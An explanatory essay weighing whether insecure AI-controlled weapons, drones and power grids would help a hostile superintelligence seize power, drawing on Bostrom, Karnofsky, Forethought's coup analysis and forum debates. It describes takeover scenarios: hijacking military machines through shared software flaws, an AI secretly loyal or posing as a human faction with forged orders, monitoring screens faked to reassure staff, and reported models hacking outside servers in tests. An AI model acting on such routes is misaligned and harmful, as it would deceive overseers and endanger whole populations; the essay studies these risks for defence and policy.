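# Does weak security in AI-controlled weapons and infrastructure make an attack by a superintelligence easier?

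## What are AI-controlled weapons and infrastructure, and what makes software insecure?

An AI-controlled system is a physical machine or process in which AI software chooses or carries out the actions, with or without a human supervisor. Examples include a drone that steers itself into a tank and a taxi that drives itself through San Francisco. Armies and utilities are putting AI in control of more of their machines, and software has always contained flaws that let outsiders make a computer do things its owner does not allow. Some people who study the risks of AI worry that a hostile superintelligence could exploit such flaws to take over other people's machines and use them as its own force. Critics doubt that it would need those machines, or that breaking into a machine is enough to control it, or that the flaws will remain once defenders have equally strong AI.

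In this argument, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws. No public system meets this definition, even if it beats every human at some tasks, so applying evidence from present systems to a superintelligence requires extrapolation.

"AI" mostly means software whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Ordinary automation follows rules that a programmer wrote out in full, such as starting a pump when the water in a tank drops below a mark. People often confuse the two because a machine can act on its own without any trained software. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

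### Who selects the target

A remote-controlled weapon is one that a distant human operates over a communication link. A typical example is the first-person-view drone, whose pilot watches its camera feed and flies it into the target by hand. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the drones at the Ukrainian front are mostly remote-controlled.

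Such a drone depends on its radio link, and both armies in Ukraine jam radio links. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a set of interviews with specialists by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, lists jamming among the main reasons for giving drones AI. In November 2025, a Ukrainian operator selected what was probably a Russian tank, the link failed, and the onboard software flew the drone the rest of the way and struck. The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe described the case in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). The Pentagon calls this kind of weapon semi-autonomous, meaning that it can attack only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

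An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Russia fielded one, the V2U, in February 2025. It reportedly uses computer vision to find, choose and attack targets. McAuliffe adds that the V2U variants Ukraine recovered late that year no longer had external communications equipment, which suggests nobody could steer them or call them back.

Supervised weapons fall between these. They select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. The Pentagon still counts them as autonomous, according to the official wording in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The clearest example still in service is the automatic air-defence mode on US Navy warships, which shoots down incoming missiles faster than a crew could respond. Modes of this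 type date back to at least the 1980s. A newer example is the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, so in practice the Altius has served as a semi-autonomous weapon.

The Altius shows that the owner partly chooses a drone's level of autonomy. If a drone could attack alone and only a software setting makes it wait for approval, an intruder who controls the software may be able to change that setting.

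It also makes the labels unreliable. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* calls the drone fully autonomous, and Ukrainian investigators found no radio antenna on it. But McAuliffe, in Salon, writes that human operators had chosen the petrol station as the target area and that the software picked only the final aim point. Labels can also overstate human control. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on control but now often covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why.

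Much military AI gives advice rather than controlling weapons directly. It sorts sensor data, proposes targets or drafts plans, and people or other machines act on the output. Just Security cites the war in Iran as a current example of AI advising on, and partly automating, the steps before and after a weapon fires. An intruder could corrupt the advice, which might be deadly, but would still need a person or another machine to act on it.

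### How much armed forces leave to AI today

Drones dominate the war in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. Both figures include drones that a pilot flies by hand, so neither measures the use of AI.

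There are no reliable counts of AI-guided drones. McAuliffe infers from the reports that drones with AI for navigation, recognition or final guidance make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. Weapons that select their own targets are rarer still. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used one in occupied Crimea, with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. In *Год до войны без людей*, Ukrainian arms makers told РБК-Украина that in most combat systems the algorithm detects targets and a commander or operator decides whether to fire.

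The United States is further along in planning autonomous weapons than in fielding them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, crediting "superintelligence", among other things, with the spread of cheap precision weapons (a much looser use of the word than the one above). The command is to reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Navy intends to mix robotic vessels into its fleet, but Congress's auditors at GAO found in March 2025 that these had to compete for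 money with traditional ships and aircraft carriers, which left little funding to build them. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists all three of the auditors' recommendations as open.

No treaty blocks these plans. In November 2026, governments agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

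### Grids, water works and vehicles

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computers that run physical processes. Most of it is ordinary automation, which doesn't require AI. On a power grid, a protective relay cuts off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and other programs adjust the output of power stations to match demand. A dispatcher can also open a switch at a substation by remote control from a hundred kilometres away.

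The power sector uses AI mainly for advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Energy Department is paying for tools that support grid operators in real time, which brings AI closer to the controls. Power generators also use AI in plant operations and to bid electricity into the market, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Bidding is close to the line between advice and action, because an accepted bid commits a plant to produce.

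Waterworks follow the same pattern. Simple controllers start pumps and dose chemicals by fixed rules, and staff adjust the settings from a control room. Some sewage plants also use trained software to regulate the air blowers in their tanks. In 2026, Arizona's regulator asked electric, gas and water utilities about AI for office work, specifically forecasting, procurement and planning.

AI control is most visible in transport. In 2025, Waymo's taxis carried paying passengers through several American cities without human drivers. Staff can advise a car remotely, but the onboard software does the driving. The Copenhagen metro has also run without drivers since 2002, but it uses ordinary automation on a closed track.

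The uses on record consistently suggest that software controls most infrastructure and that AI controls a small part of it. Nobody publishes a count of AI's share, and the utilities may not know it. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, and this is one of the things holding back wider use. No US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on operational AI by August 2026.

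That small share limits the danger less than it may seem to, because an intruder can hijack a rule-following controller as well as a trained one. AI adds new connections and new ways to fail. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies, is guidance for operators who want to add AI. The risks CISA names include a model that drifts over time and AI that bypasses a safety process.

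### A drone, and where an outsider could interfere

A hypothetical drone helps explain the terms security engineers use. It has a radio link to its operator, a flight computer that controls the motors, and an onboard AI model that recognises vehicles in camera images. Once a month, in the hangar, it downloads new software from the manufacturer's update server. The operator orders it to search a stretch of road.

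1. The operator marks the road on a laptop. The laptop turns the order into a short message and adds a signature, a number that only a holder of the secret key can compute. An outsider who has broken into the laptop does not need to steal the key, since the laptop will sign a false order just as it signs a true one.
2. The radio carries the message. Anyone in range can record it, drown it in noise or transmit something else. Encryption should make the recording useless and the signature should make forgeries fail, provided the programmers got both right.
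3. The flight computer reads the message, checks the signature and sets a course. The bytes it reads come from outside, so a mistake in the code that handles them may be open to anyone with a transmitter.
4. The AI model examines the camera picture and reports a truck. An outsider can try to fool it by changing what is in front of the camera, a weakness peculiar to trained models.
5. The flight computer sends the picture back and waits for approval, or it attacks, depending on the level of autonomy.

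The update server is not used during the flight, but whoever controls it can replace the software behind steps 3 to 5 on every drone the manufacturer has sold. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it input or alter it. Here it includes the satellite-navigation receiver, the maintenance socket and the factories that made the chips.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow, such as a factory password that nobody changed. A less obvious example is a flight computer that reserves 64 bytes of memory for each message but does not check the message's length. A longer message spills into the neighbouring memory, where the computer may store the location of the next instruction to run. Most over-long messages would merely crash the program, but an attacker could build one that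 makes the computer run the attacker's own program. Such a message is an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability.

Nobody noticed the flaw because the testers sent the drone only messages of the proper length, and it passed. These tests confirm that correct input gives correct results, but security requires that no input gives a forbidden one. Testers can't try every input, since there are 2<sup>512</sup> different messages of exactly 64 bytes, roughly a 1 followed by 154 zeros. Because an attacker needs to find only one harmful message, the defender has to rule out all of them, relying on guesswork and care unless there is a mathematical proof.

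The flaw is called a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it and no fix exists. Once the manufacturer learns of it, it can write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. In this case, a single line that checks the length might be enough. But the patch protects a drone only after someone installs it, so a drone in a crate at a depot keeps the flaw until someone unpacks and updates it.

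The manufacturer may not have written the faulty code. Companies build flight computers on operating systems and radio software that thousands of other products also use. A vulnerability in that software is a shared flaw, meaning one that is present in many machines because they run the same software or model. An exploit for this drone could then work on every machine of its type that the attacker can reach, and perhaps on other products that use the same software, such as some tractors.

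The manufacturer could put the update server behind an air gap, which is a physical separation from outside networks, and have technicians carry updates across on memory sticks. An attacker could then no longer reach the server through the internet, but could still get malicious code onto it through the sticks. A drone in flight cannot be air-gapped while it receives orders by radio. Removing the radio, as Russia seems to have done with later V2Us, prevents forged commands, but an attacker could still tamper with an update or place a deceptive scene in front of the camera. Without the radio, the owner also can't stop a drone that has gone wrong.

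The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm unauthorised interference could cause. But the department's own testers have routinely broken into weapons under development.

### Reading, disabling and hijacking

Intrusions differ in how much they let an attacker do. Someone who can only read data from the hypothetical drone learns where it is and what its camera records. Someone who can disable it can make it crash, land or fail to start, though a jammer may be enough to do this without an intrusion. Someone who hijacks it can make it carry out their commands. Hijacking usually requires more than disabling, because the attacker must know which commands the drone accepts, keep the owner from taking it back, and have some way to tell what it is doing.

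News reports tend to call all three "hacking", but their military value differs greatly. An attacker who disables a drone only deprives its owner of it, while one who hijacks it can also use it as a weapon. The claim that insecure weapons would give a superintelligence a ready-made force therefore depends on hijacking, and a record of stolen data or crashed computers supports it only indirectly. The distinction matters less for infrastructure, because an attacker who can only switch off a power grid can still leave hospitals and water pumps without electricity.

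## How could insecure machines help a superintelligence attack?

The worry about hijacked machines rests on five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Many dangerous or vital machines obey software commands. An inventory of what armies and utilities own would settle this, and it would have to include ordinary automation as well as AI.
2. These machines contain flaws that an attacker can use. The evidence is the record of flaws in software already in service, and what happened when people tried to break into weapons and control systems. A flaw is usable only if the attacker can get input to it.
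3. A superintelligence could find and use flaws in many of the machines at once. Nobody can test this directly, so the nearest evidence is what present AI can do and how many machines share the same software. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during internal security tests and hacked the servers of outside companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). A few companies' servers are a long way from an air force.
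4. Control would last long enough to matter. Past intrusions give some idea of how quickly owners notice and take their machines back. Physical limits count as well. A small hijacked quadcopter usually needs a fresh battery within the hour, and at present a person has to fit it.
5. The force gained would change the outcome. Military history bears on this, and so does the question of what a superintelligence could do without other people's machines. Critics press hardest here, because an AI able to hijack an army may have easier ways to win.

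If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. They probably aren't independent, though, because an AI that could find flaws in thousands of machines would likely also be good at locking their owners out. The argument also concludes only that an attack becomes easier. Even if a hijacked fleet were far from enough to decide a war, it could save the attacker from having to build weapons in secret.

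### Where the argument came from

The argument's claim about hacking is older than its claim about weapons. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. Military force comes under a different superpower, technology research, so Bostrom's AI gets its weapons mainly by inventing them.

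Bostrom also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would outclass all the world's security teams combined, so almost by definition it could break into a great many machines. The dispute is then about whether any AI will ever be that good, and how useful the ability would be. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to us with our relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

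In 2015 the Google engineer Zach Musgrave and the philosopher of science Bryan Roberts wrote in The Atlantic that the trouble with AI weapons was how easily people could corrupt and hack them. According to a summary by LSE, Roberts's university, they did not expect a robot takeover but feared that human hackers would turn the weapons into "indiscriminate death machines", more dangerous than the same weapons with a person in control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, similarly warns that attackers may exploit flaws in the AI systems that defenders deploy. Both warnings are about human attackers, but they also support the takeover argument, since a superintelligence can by definition do whatever a human hacker can.

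Holden Karnofsky connects hacking to weapons in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He describes Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI hacks into software across the world, and then argues that the danger doesn't require a superintelligence. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies might infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment.

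Karnofsky is more guarded about weapons. He thinks AIs could perhaps take control of them if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs helping those people. That is a large assumption, because the defenders' own AIs would have to turn against them. In his scenario, AIs might also recruit human allies, develop bioweapons or help manufacture robots with back doors, which are hidden ways to take control later. They wouldn't need to hack military drones if they were already flying them as part of their ordinary work.

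*If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour...*, an essay on the blog AI Horizon, makes the argument most directly. It calls for a ban on remote-controlled weapons and argues that an AI good enough at hacking could take over a remote-controlled weapon just as well as an autonomous one, so anyone worried about dangerous AI should treat the two alike. An AI that decided to bomb the White House would have a much better chance if the world's military bases were full of remotely controlled drones and artillery than if only people on the spot could fire the weapons.

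An attacker might find autonomous drones harder to reach than remote-controlled ones, but much easier to use. A remote-controlled drone has to keep its receiver on, which gives an intruder a way in during the flight, whereas later versions of Russia's autonomous V2U drone apparently had no external communications. But autonomous drones fly themselves, while someone who hijacks a thousand remote-controlled drones has to fly them all, over links that can carry a thousand video feeds.

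*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post whose title refers to the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, replies to sceptics who cannot see how a computer program could hurt anyone. It argues that an AI would need no exotic technology, because ordinary drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons can kill people in huge numbers. In the scenario, a superhuman AI quietly takes control of the leading AI laboratories and encourages companies and armies to automate. After some years it turns the machines on their owners, while the monitoring screens show the staff that all is well. One reader objected that this undermines the case for restricting AI itself, because the story could never reach its last step if people kept real control of the dangerous machines. The reader was close to saying that security is what matters, although the author could answer that an AI this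 persuasive would talk its way past the controls.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, runs the best-known campaign against autonomous weapons. It worries mainly about arms races, accidental escalation, and cheap drones that would let one person kill thousands, all of which would remain dangers even if nobody could hack the weapons.

### Taking over an army that already exists

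Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of hijacking in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their attacker is usually a person, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. They describe four ways to seize a state with military AI. The AI's designers might make it obey one leader or train it to be secretly loyal to someone, neither of which would require a break-in. Someone might also build a new robot army in secret or hack the state's existing one.

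In the hacking route, an army has already replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous machines when a small group gets sole use of an AI that is far better at hacking than anything the defenders have. The group uses the AI to find flaws in many kinds of military machine at about the same time, then disables some machines and seizes others. In one illustration, a president opposed by the legislature does this to the country's own forces, imposes martial law with the robots that still work, and dissolves the legislature.

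To address readers' likely doubts, the paper gives two reasons to think it possible to hack enough machines at once. The first is the gap in ability between the attacker's AI and everyone else's. The second is that many machines may share the same flaws. If one company's AI is by far the best at designing weapons, it may design most of them and, in a hurry, reuse the same software throughout. An attacker might need about 1,000 exploits to hack 10,000 robots running 1,000 different programs, but only five if the robots ran five programs.

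The second reason is better supported than the first, because armies already buy in bulk and manufacturers already reuse code. The first reason, the gap in ability, depends on a forecast about who will have the best AI and whether they will share it. A rival with an equally good AI could look for the same flaws and patch them.

A hostile superintelligence could take the same route without a human leader. The authors note that someone might unwittingly stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, and that the AI might later seize power for itself. Unlike a president, an AI acting alone would have no right to obedience, and it couldn't call on sympathetic officers or claim to be defending the constitution unless it impersonated someone who could.

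Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. That still seems right, since people fly most of the drones in Ukraine and no army has replaced its infantry with robots.

### Would a fraction of the forces be enough?

The authors think an attacker could succeed without seizing a whole army. They write that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In their examples, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981.

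Davidson explained how this can work in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side, so what each does depends on what he or she expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. The lack of visible opposition then makes the announcement more believable. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, so long as they didn't know that about each other. If two-thirds of the army were loyal and knew it, the plotters would lose.

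The three coups are not equally strong evidence for this, despite their small headcounts. Gabon is a poor example of success because French paratroopers restored M'Ba about two days after he was ousted in February 1964 (the source gives the year as 1963). Jerry Rawlings, who led the coup in Ghana, stayed in power until 2001. But he had already ruled the country in 1979 and was popular with the lower ranks, so he had many more than ten soldiers behind him. In Dahomey, sixty men did remove a president for good. The small forces in Ghana and Dahomey won because, unlike in Gabon, nobody stronger chose to fight them.

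Soldiers would have fewer reasons to stand aside for an attacker that is plainly a machine than for human plotters. The paper lists the usual reasons for not intervening in a coup, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, popular support for the plotters, and confusion about what is happening until it is too late. Several of these don't apply to a machine. Soldiers who hesitate to shoot their comrades would not hesitate to shoot down a stolen drone, and they would have no reason to join the winning side if the winner might kill everyone. Confusion would still help the attacker, so a superintelligence might do best to pose as a human faction, using forged orders and broadcasts to make the army think it was watching an ordinary coup.

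Otherwise it would have to keep the rest of the army out of the fight by force. Suppose that all of a country's weapons are equally good, and that the attacker hijacks a share *h* and disables a share *d*. The defenders keep 1 − *h* − *d*, so the attacker has more weapons once

2*h* + *d* > 1.

Hijacking a weapon shifts the balance twice as much as disabling it, because the defenders lose the weapon and the attacker gains it. If the attacker hijacks a tenth of the weapons and disables none, the defenders still have nine times as many. To outnumber them, the attacker must also disable more than 80% of the original force. Discussing secretly loyal AI in the interview, Davidson similarly said that 10% would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

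Real weapons aren't equal, and surprise or a good choice of targets can make up for having fewer of them. But hijacking a fraction of the weapons seems to be enough only if most of the others are out of action. Disabling weapons might therefore matter more than hijacking them, and it is often easier.

An attack on humanity also differs from a coup because it would have to deal with every army, including those that run on different software. A coup takes only one country, and its neighbours usually accept the new government. Davidson and his co-authors think that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control the rest of the world. Hijacked robots would only have helped the attacker seize that first country, though, and controlling the rest would depend on the technology the attacker had by then.

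A superintelligence that won the initial attack could still fail to keep control. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that had to return power because too much of society refused to cooperate with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse. But a superintelligence with a hijacked army and no robot workforce would still depend on human mechanics, miners and power engineers.

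### The pilot who refuses

Human soldiers can refuse orders, a safeguard that an army of machines lacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as one of history's crucial checks on power. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same. A president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup.

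The AI Horizon essay gives a hacking example in which an AI sends a pilot plausible-sounding orders to bomb the pilot's own seat of government. The essay expresses hope that the pilot would refuse. A drone would carry out the same order if it came with a valid signature.

Human pilots protect against this kind of attack because they can use their own judgement and because nobody can install new software in them. An attacker has to deceive or persuade each crew separately, and any crew that isn't fooled can warn the others, whereas the same attack works on every drone that shares a flaw.

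A person's willingness to refuse orders helps only if the weapon can't be used without them. The operator of a remote-controlled drone would presumably also refuse a superior's order to attack parliament, but an intruder who has taken over the link can command the drone directly. This is the best reason for treating remote-controlled and autonomous weapons alike, as the essay does.

A human crew would not stop every attack. A pilot ordered to bomb parliament would recognize the building, but crews know many targets only by coordinates and a short description written by someone else. A superintelligence that had corrupted the data could describe a friendly barracks as an enemy depot. The supervisors Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize, who merely press a button, would catch very little.

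Davidson and his co-authors want autonomous military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. They write that military AI currently only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A machine that could refuse might well stop a president who gave an unlawful order through the normal channels. Refusal is a weaker defence against hackers, because the rules for when to refuse are software, and an intruder with enough control could delete them.

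### Adding force and removing resistance

Taking over weapons would add to the attacker's force, while shutting down infrastructure such as a power grid would only make the defenders less able to resist.

A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* thought that an AI might be able to defeat humanity through sabotage alone. In this scenario, people gradually let AI run food production, industry and transport because it does the job better, with safeguards that most of them consider adequate. The AI then sabotages all of it. People starve, freeze or go without medicine, governments collapse, and the survivors are too few and too disorganised to resist. Another reader, who lived in China, wrote that almost everything there depended on internet access and that losing it for a few weeks would do significant harm.

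Shutting down a power grid can be easier than hijacking a drone, because the intruder only has to make machines stop working. But a drone can do its damage in one flight, while a city can get through a short blackout, so the attacker would have to keep the power off while repair crews tried to restore it.

Shutting down the power grid would also hurt the attacker, because a superintelligence runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes killing people as the easier part of a takeover. The harder part is automating the economy, which has to come first because an AI that got rid of its human workers too soon would have nobody to keep its machines running. A sensible attacker would therefore leave the grid alone until it had its own power supply, or would cause short local failures to slow an army down while it seized the weapons.

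Some people who want limits on intelligent weapons argue that weapons deserve attention first because they act fastest. A missile can destroy a city in a day, whereas economic pressure takes months or years and gives people time to notice. Their opponents reply that an AI that fired a few stolen missiles would reveal itself, and that even governments that agree on little else might then agree to switch off the data centres. Hijacked weapons would help most if the first strike also prevented that response, which would require the attacker to seize or disable a great many machines at once.

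## Would a superintelligence need to hijack existing machines?

An AI that could seize or disable thousands of weapons at once might be capable enough to win without them. Humanity would then lose even if drones and power grids were more secure, though in a different way. This objection is harder to answer than doubts about whether the machines can be hacked, because it can be made even if they are insecure.

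People have mostly made this argument in passing. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute wrote that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, seemed to think autonomous weapons were unimportant. The institute had not seen anyone argue for this view in detail or in writing. The versions on internet forums are short and don't all make the same claim.

### The case that the weapons hardly matter

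One argument that a superintelligence would not need to hijack existing machines is that it could instead manipulate people, steal money, design a pathogen, build its own robots or use some technology that no human has thought of. Guarding against any one of these would achieve little, the argument goes, so people should work on making sure that nobody builds a hostile superintelligence. Much more is known about some of these methods than others. Criminals already use computers to manipulate people and steal money, but nobody can estimate the probability of a technology beyond human knowledge or rule it out.

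A more moderate version of this argument accepts that existing drone armies would help a superintelligence, but only very little, because the AI could build its own army and get humans to do its physical work in the meantime. Its proponents add that military research isn't bringing superintelligence much closer, since military engineers are mainly teaching drones to fly straight and recognise tanks. That seems a fair point about where a superintelligence would come from, but it doesn't affect what the AI could use once it existed.

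Other critics think the weapons are irrelevant because they don't affect what optimists and pessimists disagree about. Pessimists hold that an AI moderately smarter than people could easily kill everyone, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to. Optimists often don't dispute either claim, but argue that developers will have many chances to notice and correct bad behaviour first. The dispute is then about how visible the early signs will be, how suddenly AI will improve, and whether companies and governments will react. The critics' argument works only if killing everyone really would be easy, which some researchers deny.

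A reader gave the tightest version of this argument in the discussion of *Limit intelligent weapons*, a forum post calling for a global agreement to restrict such weapons. Suppose an AI uses weapons in a way its operators don't want, and they try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, some people are still alive, and the AI was probably never able to kill everyone. If they never succeed, the AI was strong enough to get weapons for itself. The reader concluded that giving an AI weapons affects how bad the smaller disasters are, but never whether humanity survives.

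Whether people can stop an AI depends partly on what it controls when they try, but the dilemma treats this as a fixed property of the AI. Engineers might discover a hostile AI a month before it could build its own weapons. If it controls no existing weapons, they cut the power to its data centre. If it controls the air defences around the building and enough drones to keep soldiers away, it may get the month it needs.

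How often stolen weapons could decide whether an AI's attack succeeds depends on how quickly AI improves. If an AI went from harmless to unbeatable over a weekend, there would be almost no time when they could, and the critics would be right in practice. If the change took years, they could do so for much longer.

### How sure are the other routes?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe. RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. According to passages quoted by The Sociable, the researchers found that none of the three would plausibly cause extinction unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. They thought that mass-produced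 gases with an extreme warming effect could make the Earth uninhabitable, but were unsure what AI would contribute.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the method of killing hardly matters once an AI controls society. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or get a few people to make a weapon under some pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. The AI would also have no need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

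Both could be right, since they answer different questions. RAND asked whether anything could kill everyone, while the Observatory assumed an AI had already taken over. Neither explains how an AI would take over, which is when other people's weapons would be useful. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore only weak evidence that a takeover would be hard, and the Observatory's reply is no evidence that it would be easy.

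The distinction also somewhat weakens a point made by another reader of *Limit intelligent weapons*, that even firing every nuclear weapon in the world would leave survivors. Existing weapons are therefore a poor means of extinction, but an attacker seeking control would only have to defeat the far smaller number of people able to switch it off.

### What an extra obstacle costs

Even an AI that could do without stolen weapons might prefer to have them. The post's author argues that a covert operation is more likely to be discovered the larger it is and the longer it takes. An AI building weapons in secret would need a sophisticated factory. The author thinks it very unlikely that the factory could be hidden in a secret location, and somewhat more plausible that a shell company could own it.

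Suppose, for illustration, that such a project has a 5% chance of discovery each month. Over two years, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71%. If hijacking existing machines took two months to prepare at the same monthly risk, the chance would be about 10%. A superintelligence might be much better at hiding, which would make the difference small. At a monthly risk of 0.1%, hijacking would lower the chance of discovery from about 2.4% to 0.2%.

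One reader objected that a superintelligence would not need to act covertly. The Chinese games company NetDragon had already given a chatbot the title of chief executive, and a superintelligence in that position could out-compete other firms and pay people to do what it wanted. This is a good answer to the argument about secret factories, but it depends on society letting an AI grow rich and buy robots for years without interfering. It does not show that an AI could win against opposition.

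Hijacking also helps the attacker because the machines belong to somebody else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which groups played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half of the two-hour session, they faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were spreading through the world's computer networks. In the scenario, AI was in control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

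If the players blamed China, they wanted a response that was incompatible with the one they wanted if they blamed terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that a rogue AI would have spread so far by then that an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted backup systems and secure communications in place beforehand, and a plan for finding compromised machines, including robots, and shutting them down. The scenario's designers decided how far the AI had spread, so the exercises aren't evidence that a real AI could spread that far. They do show how much a week of confusion about who was responsible might help an attacker. A robot army that an AI had built itself would cause less confusion, because nobody would think it belonged to China.

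A large robot army would probably raise the risk moderately, whoever owned it. Without robots to hijack, an AI that wanted to seize power by force would have to recruit soldiers or build its own robots. But robots could also help the defence, if people had weaker AIs they trusted to command them against a stronger, escaped AI. By the rough count used earlier for a coup, where *h* is the share of weapons hijacked and *d* the share disabled, the robots help the defenders on balance if 2*h* + *d* is below 1 and hurt them if it is above 1. A country that expects to rely on robots for its defence therefore has more reason to care about their security than one that does not.

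Also, the claim that weapons are unnecessary applies only to an attacker with other ways to win. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyberweapons are a credible path to catastrophe even without a superintelligence. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes his 2018 judgement that existing autonomous weapons already carry most of the risks of robot soldiers. Even the reader who posed the dilemma accepted that keeping weapons away from AI might save lives. Whether a disaster that kills millions deserves attention when extinction is possible is a separate dispute about priorities.

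### Putting numbers on it

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the other routes. Let *a* be the probability that an attacker would succeed without hijacking anything, and *h* the probability that it would succeed by hijacking. If the two are independent, the attacker fails only when both fail, so its total chance of success is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) = *a* + *h*(1 − *a*).

If *h* = 0.2 and the attacker is already nearly certain to win, with *a* = 0.95, the chance to hijack machines raises its total probability of winning only to 0.96. If *a* = 0.30, the same *h* raises the total to 0.44. Critics who call the increase a rounding error are in effect assuming that the attacker is nearly certain to win without hijacking machines.

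Even in the first case, one percentage point matters when everyone's life is at stake. Humanity's chance of surviving falls from 5% to 4%, a drop of one fifth. In the second case it also drops by a fifth, from 70% to 56%, but that is a loss of 14 percentage points.

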